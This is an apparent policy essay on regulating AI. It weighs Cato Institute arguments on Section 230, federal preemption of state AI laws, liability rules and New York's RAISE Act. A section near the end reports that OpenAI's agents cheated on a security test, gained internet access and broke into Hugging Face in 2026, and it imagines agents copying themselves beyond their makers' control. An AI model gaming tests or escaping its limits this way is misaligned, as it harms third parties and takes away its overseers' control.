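
This is a problem for any policy of waiting for evidence. The government waited, its own agency gathered the evidence and asked for a remedy, and Congress did not provide one. By then companies had built businesses on the data and had good reason to defend them. A later law could not fully undo the harm either. One commissioner thought the majority's proposal too broad, but pointed out in a separate statement, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), that personal information "cannot be retrieved" once it has spread.

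Defenders reply that the alternatives would have been worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in its short guide *Section 230* (2023) that ordinary people's speech online depends on protecting the services that carry it, from email to Wikipedia. A small forum that had to defend a lawsuit over every nasty comment would probably close or delete anything controversial.

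The Cato Institute has argued against one of the strictest remedies for social media's effects on children, Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025. It argues that children will still see the same sites while logged out, without the parental controls attached to youth accounts, or will move to more obscure platforms. It adds that adults will have to prove their age too, which creates stores of identity data for hackers to steal. Cato recommends relying on parents and education instead. These are good objections to a ban, but they don't show that the earlier policy worked. They also have little bearing on privacy laws that limit what companies collect, since those laws would leave less for hackers to steal.

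### Whether AI is different enough

The other main reply is that AI is unlike the internet because models can act by themselves and gain abilities that their makers did not plan. A website in 1997 mostly displayed what people put on it, so Section 230 could leave responsibility with whoever posted harmful material. When an AI agent attacks a computer system without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, there is no equivalent of that person. The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it may not have foreseen the attack.

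In TechRadar's *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation*, Lance Ulanoff uses internet history to argue against light-touch regulation of AI, because nobody fully understands what harm its worldwide use could do. Weinberg goes further and cites predictions by AI companies' leaders that AI could destroy civilisation. Neither writer is responding to Cato.

The Clinton framework offers some support for this reply. It warned against assuming that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet, because the internet was a different kind of technology. By the same reasoning, nobody should assume that 1990s internet policy fits AI.

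Defenders can repeat Cato's point that past technologies did more good than harm, but that doesn't address systems that act without a user's instruction. Thierer more practically proposes treating frontier models separately. Federal bodies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would oversee the models' safety and security, with more authority and funding if Congress chooses. The Cato Institute similarly welcomed a White House proposal in 2026 to give national security agencies enough technical expertise to understand what frontier models can do. Both positions go beyond the 1990s approach to the internet, under which no federal agency examined new websites for dangerous abilities.

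### One national rulebook

The 1990s comparison is more useful to Cato on the narrower question of who should make the rules. Section 230 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act are examples of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Thierer told Congress that America would not have led in digital technology if "50 State Computer Bureaus" had licensed it. He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills across the country, including over 130 in New York.

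In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it, while 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). A five-year compromise failed to win support in the Senate, which voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had at first supported the idea, decided that Congress should pass federal protections for children and privacy before it blocked the states. Tennessee had already passed a law against unauthorized AI copies of musicians' voices.

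The moratorium was a much bigger step than its 1990s precedents. The tax act began with a three-year ban on particular taxes and let 13 states keep the access taxes they already had. Section 230 settled a specific question about liability. Neither stopped the states from making other rules for the internet.

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 was narrower than the moratorium. Under it, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and local control over where data centres go. The Cato Institute responded that this division of authority was in line with the Constitution. It described AI policy as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, in which each layer may need a different mix of federal and state rules. The federal government would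 lead on model development because models cross state borders.

Cato criticized parts of the White House framework. It doubted that age checks can protect privacy, and it wanted Congress to declare that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, whereas the White House would leave the question to the courts. It also saw "apparent hypocrisy" in an administration that asked for protections against government censorship while in a dispute with Anthropic. But it endorsed the framework's general direction, arguing that light regulation had let America lead in the internet age.

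### The case for letting states experiment

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that states can act faster than Congress and are closer to the people AI affects. They find complaints about a patchwork of state laws unconvincing, since makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all deal with local rules and AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. Weinberg adds that California's SB 53 applies only to a few very rich companies, for which the compliance cost is a "rounding error". He wants Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further.

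Thierer cites food and drug safety as a precedent for preemption, and he is right that Congress has displaced some state rules there. But it did so alongside extensive federal regulation, including approval of new drugs before sale. These industries show that a single set of national rules can work, but not that those rules can be light.

Huddleston, whom Marar quotes, makes a better argument about privacy laws. When states regulate in different ways, a company can't just follow the strictest law everywhere, so it has to pay to comply with each one. Thierer also worries about the opposite problem, in which California sets a standard that everyone follows. Different laws could cause these two problems, but no single law could fully cause both, because a standard that everyone follows is not a patchwork. It would help to know which state laws cause which problem. Weinberg says he has seen no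 systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation.

Preemption is an uncomfortable cause for libertarians, who usually prefer decentralised government. One answer comes from a 1997 *Cato Journal* article, quoted by Thierer, in which the law professor Dan Burk argued that a state "cannot be permitted to dictate to the entire country". On this view, federal limits on state power protect experimentation, because no other state can try lighter rules if online services have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Libertarians can also reply that they value decentralisation because it protects individual liberty, and that a state government can threaten liberty too.

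Burk's argument works best against rules on how companies train models that they will sell nationwide. It is much weaker against rules on how a local employer or landlord uses AI, because another state can easily choose differently. This fits Thierer's proposal to preempt state rules on development while letting states punish harmful uses under general laws. But a model's harms can also cross state borders. If a model built in California helps someone attack a hospital in Ohio, Ohio has a legitimate interest in how the developer tested it. If Congress blocks Ohio's rule without passing a federal one, Ohio is left without a rule on that testing.

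Cato's argument from uncertainty also complicates the case for a national rulebook. If designing a full framework for AI now is hubris, letting one government decide how little regulation is enough is also risky. State experiments would produce some of the evidence that Cato wants to wait for. A national rulebook would also give more power over AI to federal officials, whose unpredictable treatment of Anthropic had alarmed Cato's own scholars.

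## Using existing law instead of advance rules

The Cato Institute wants government at any level to rely mostly on existing law, which applies to people whatever technology they use. In its 2025 commentary, Cato argues that "a web of existing laws", including those on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, can handle "much of the possible downside" of AI. By saying "much", Cato concedes that these laws would leave some of the downside unaddressed, but it does not identify which part in the commentary.

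In March 2026, the Cato Institute wrote that there is "no AI exception to existing law" and that state attorneys general from New Jersey to California already recognise this. AEI, another free-market think tank in Washington, similarly argues that a defendant shouldn't escape liability by blaming the AI or face extra liability just for using it.

### A biased hiring tool, from injury to remedy

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen job applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool passes 300 men and 180 women to the next round, although nobody set it to favor men. A rejected woman can still bring a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers practices with a discriminatory effect (known as disparate impact) as well as deliberate discrimination.

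She first files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. The commission can investigate, seek a settlement or sue the employer itself. If it does none of these, she can sue. In court she has to identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity. Women passed at 60 percent of the men's rate, and under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, anything below 80 percent is a warning sign. The employer must then show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, she can win by showing that it refused an equally good alternative that would have excluded fewer women.

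If she wins, the employer pays her lost wages and legal fees, and the court can order it to change the tool. She can't get punitive damages unless the discrimination was intentional. The company that made the tool may have to pay too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue a maker of screening software as an agent of the employers that used it. (The ruling let the case go ahead; it did not find that Workday had discriminated.)

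This example supports Cato's argument. The applicant doesn't have to explain how the model scored her, because the legal test is based on results. But she does need someone to enforce the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so she would probably have to find her own lawyer or a willing state agency.

Cato also wants courts to apply existing laws to AI "without adopting novel legal theories". This restriction matters because many AI cases will raise fairly new questions, like the one the judge in California answered about whether a software company can be an employer's agent. If judges always choose the familiar answer, existing law will cover fewer AI harms than one would expect from the phrase "no AI exception".

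*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, which rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Tech Policy Press reports that defamation and wrongful-death cases against AI companies are under way in the United States, and that one has been settled.

### When someone else misuses the model

AI-assisted fraud is harder to remedy. Existing law clearly covers the fraudster, but a fraudster may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The developer is easier to find and much more likely to have money.

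Cato's scholars are reluctant to hold AI developers liable. In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Solowey (2024) criticized the FAIRR Act, a bill that would remove or weaken the requirement to prove an AI provider's state of mind. He argued that negligence cases rightly depend on whether harm was foreseeable, since it makes little sense to blame people for harm they had no reason to prevent. Under that standard, people could still sue a developer who carelessly ignored an obvious danger. The White House framework of March 2026, whose general direction Cato endorsed, leaves less room for such suits. According to The Fulcrum, it would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and it warns Congress against open-ended liability.

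Cato offers lawsuits as the alternative to advance rules, so each limit on lawsuits weakens that alternative. Londoño (2026) discussed the subject in *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?*, a letter the Washington Post published on 5 October.

### Where lawsuits fall short

Most accidental harms from AI would lead to negligence claims. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. A judge and jury then decide whether the defendant owes compensation, according to Fathom, an AI governance group.

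Fault and causation are difficult to prove when a model does something nobody expected. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on an AI agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to establish liability properly after a harm. They propose thorough safety documentation, drawing on liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. If they are right, some advance rules would make after-the-fact remedies work better, because plaintiffs need that documentation as evidence.

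Other harms have no obvious plaintiff. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley asked Gary Marcus why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, recalls answering that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law has no good way to deal with, say, a foreign actor who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Each reader loses too little to sue, and the actor is out of reach. State attorneys general can bring some cases on the public's behalf, but they still need a defendant and a law that applies.

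Marcus wants both liability and regulation, as in aviation. He was replying to the investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, not to Cato. Farrar and Kierans and colleagues were not responding to Cato either.

The last problem is that a firm can't pay more than it owns. If *p* is the chance of a harm, *H* its size and *W* what the firm is worth, then

$$\text{expected liability} = p \times \min(H, W)$$

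A hypothetical firm worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected liability is only $100 million, even if the victims are certain to win in court, because the firm can't pay more than it is worth. If the firm could eliminate the risk by spending $500 million on safety, society would gain twice that amount. The firm's owners would lose $400 million, however, so a firm that responded only to the threat of lawsuits wouldn't do it.

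Fines imposed after the harm are also limited by what the firm can pay. A required test avoids this problem because the firm has to run it while it is still solvent. The limit matters very little for hiring tools, since almost any employer can cover a few years' wages, but it matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, where there may be no one left to collect the money.

### Stronger liability, or a trade

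Some people who share Cato's preference for courts over regulators want to change the law to give courts a larger role. Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), the bill would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a harmful model as they would over a defective toy.

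Product liability might help plaintiffs less than its reputation for being strict suggests. Under strict liability, the victim needn't prove fault. But in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball points out that influential guidance for judges changed this in 1998 for design defects. Courts that follow it weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. A dangerous tendency in a model would usually be a design defect, so the victim would still have to argue about what the developer should have done.

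Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has gone furthest in adapting tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to catastrophic AI risk. In a 2024 paper he proposed strict liability for some advanced AI development, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Because a firm that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for it, the punitive damages would make the firm pay for the risk while it still has money, even if nobody was malicious or reckless.

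In the example of the invented firm, lawsuits after a catastrophe would leave $0.9 billion of its expected harm unpaid. If the same carelessness had a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $9 billion would make up the difference. If the chance were 1 in 100, the award would have to be $90 billion, nearly everything the firm has. Below about 1 in 110, the firm could not pay a large enough award. Weil's idea therefore works best when smaller accidents often precede catastrophes, and fails when none do. American courts would also be an obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and a near miss may cause very little damage to compensate.

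Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their risks unless they are also liable. A company that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure against. No private insurer could pay out $1 trillion, but one that covered the first $50 billion would have a strong reason to inspect the lab it insured.

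Ball's proposal is nearly the opposite of Weil's. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would give developers legal certainty and the public outside inspection that it doesn't have now. However, a lax certifier could leave victims with neither good safety nor anyone to sue. Because the protection covers misuse by customers, it also wouldn't obviously apply when a model does something harmful that no customer asked for.

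### The intrusions of 2026

That situation arose in July 2026, when, as Farrar recounts, OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hulio (2026), in *Humans are Still Responsible When AI Causes Damage*, reports that OpenAI later warned dozens of outside organisations that its models had done possibly worrying things during training or testing. OpenAI rated most of the cases it had found so far as minor.

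Criminal charges look unpromising because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff were apparently surprised. Product liability is also a poor fit, because the company was testing the agents and hadn't sold them to anyone.

Negligence is the most plausible claim. Hulio, the chief executive of an AI company, argues that people at OpenAI chose the agents' tools, set their permissions and authorised the test, so an escape reveals a failure in the safeguards they built. He adds that a company that treats disobedience as a known property of its agents can't also use it as an excuse. His argument seems right, and it gets stronger with each incident. OpenAI could argue that nobody foresaw the first intrusion, but no developer can say that about the next one. A victim would still have to prove a loss,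 and many states restrict negligence claims over purely financial losses.

In principle, existing law handles these incidents fairly well, because there was an identifiable company with money and it disclosed what had happened. In practice, the incidents may not lead to much litigation, because victims with small losses have little reason to sue. Marcus complained in September that the Trump administration had done nothing about OpenAI's string of security incidents either.

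Farrar describes how Weinstock and two colleagues, following medieval English animal law, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. A city's error-prone chatbot is like a small pet dog, whose owner pays for the occasional bite. An AI system that drives a car is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have modified is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate, and a dangerous system that no one controls is like a wolf.

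Farrar uses the July intrusion as an example of the wolves. The comparison is slightly inexact, since OpenAI ran the agents and could pay for the damage. But if agents like these copied themselves onto other people's machines and kept running after the company lost control of them, a court might still be able to find the company negligent, though it couldn't order the agents to stop.

### What Cato would add to existing law

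Cato's scholars have begun to accept that existing law isn't enough for frontier AI. The clearest example is their response to proposals for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, which a federal agency oversees. In July 2026 Lawfare described a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop such a plan.

Frazier replied on the Cato Institute's blog on 13 August that the cyber, biological, surveillance and loss-of-control risks of frontier models are real, and that existing government institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate" them. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), he objected to the single regulator mainly on constitutional grounds. Congress can't give coercive power to a private body and leave it unsupervised. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains one reason: if a few businesses choose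 their industry's rules, the rest must follow rules set by competitors whose interests may conflict with theirs. But close government supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Frazier thinks this happened with stockbrokers, as Congress gave federal officials steadily more control over the private regulators.

His alternative is a network of specialised private evaluators. One for cybersecurity might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models are capable enough to be covered and set a minimum standard for the evaluations. Private experts would test and audit the models, but a federal agency would either make any decision to suspend a model's deployment or review it before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews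 in advance.

This goes well beyond existing law, because it is a system of advance rules under which officials could stop a release. Frazier even looks forward to "streamlined approval of models". The restrictions would cover only the most capable models and particular dangers, so one could still call it permissionless innovation with an exception for compelling cases. But Frazier's post of 10 September reserves new governance for clear market failures and harmful regulatory uncertainty, and its summary sounds considerably narrower than this system.

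Londoño has moved in a similar direction, with conditions. On 9 October, in the summary of *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño 2026), he wrote that a federal framework like the one Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it displaced state laws. Four days later he welcomed the Joint Commitment between the White House and AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. In his November post on the new Congress, he also assumes that some new statute is worth having.

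Others, though not replying to Cato, have less confidence in voluntary promises. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* likewise calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

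Voluntary commitments can acquire legal force, though. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that they can become industry best practice, which courts can then use to judge whether a company was negligent. This is probably the best argument for Cato's combination of self-regulation and existing law, but the risk of liability also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

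### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, was more binding. It applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety plan for their most powerful models and use "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million, but private parties could not sue. In effect, the bill applied negligence law's standard of reasonable care but let an official enforce it before anyone was hurt.

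Frazier opposed the bill in 2025, before he joined Cato. He argued that its penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked resources, that key terms were ambiguous, and that there might not be enough independent auditors. Peter Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, answered him by name in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI. Salib thought these criticisms weren't exactly wrong but would apply to almost any law, because every statute has some vague terms and every enforcer has a limited budget. He thought it more useful to compare the bill with the law that would pass instead, and he expected Congress to pass nothing.

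Events have mostly supported Salib. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern more widely. The strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that resembled industry practice had become law. Salib had also predicted that states might copy one another's safety laws instead of writing incompatible ones. In June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify RAISE along with similar measures from California and Illinois, which suggests that at least one large developer could accept them. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December.

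However, the amended law is weak. A $3 million penalty is trivial to a company that spends $100 million on a training run, so Frazier's worry about small penalties is more justified now than when he raised it. The lawmakers who sponsored three state laws called the summer's intrusions a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

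Frazier's August 2026 plan would in some ways be stricter on developers than even the original version of RAISE, because outside evaluators would test their models and a federal agency could delay a release. He and Salib still disagree mainly about whether a state should act when Congress has not.
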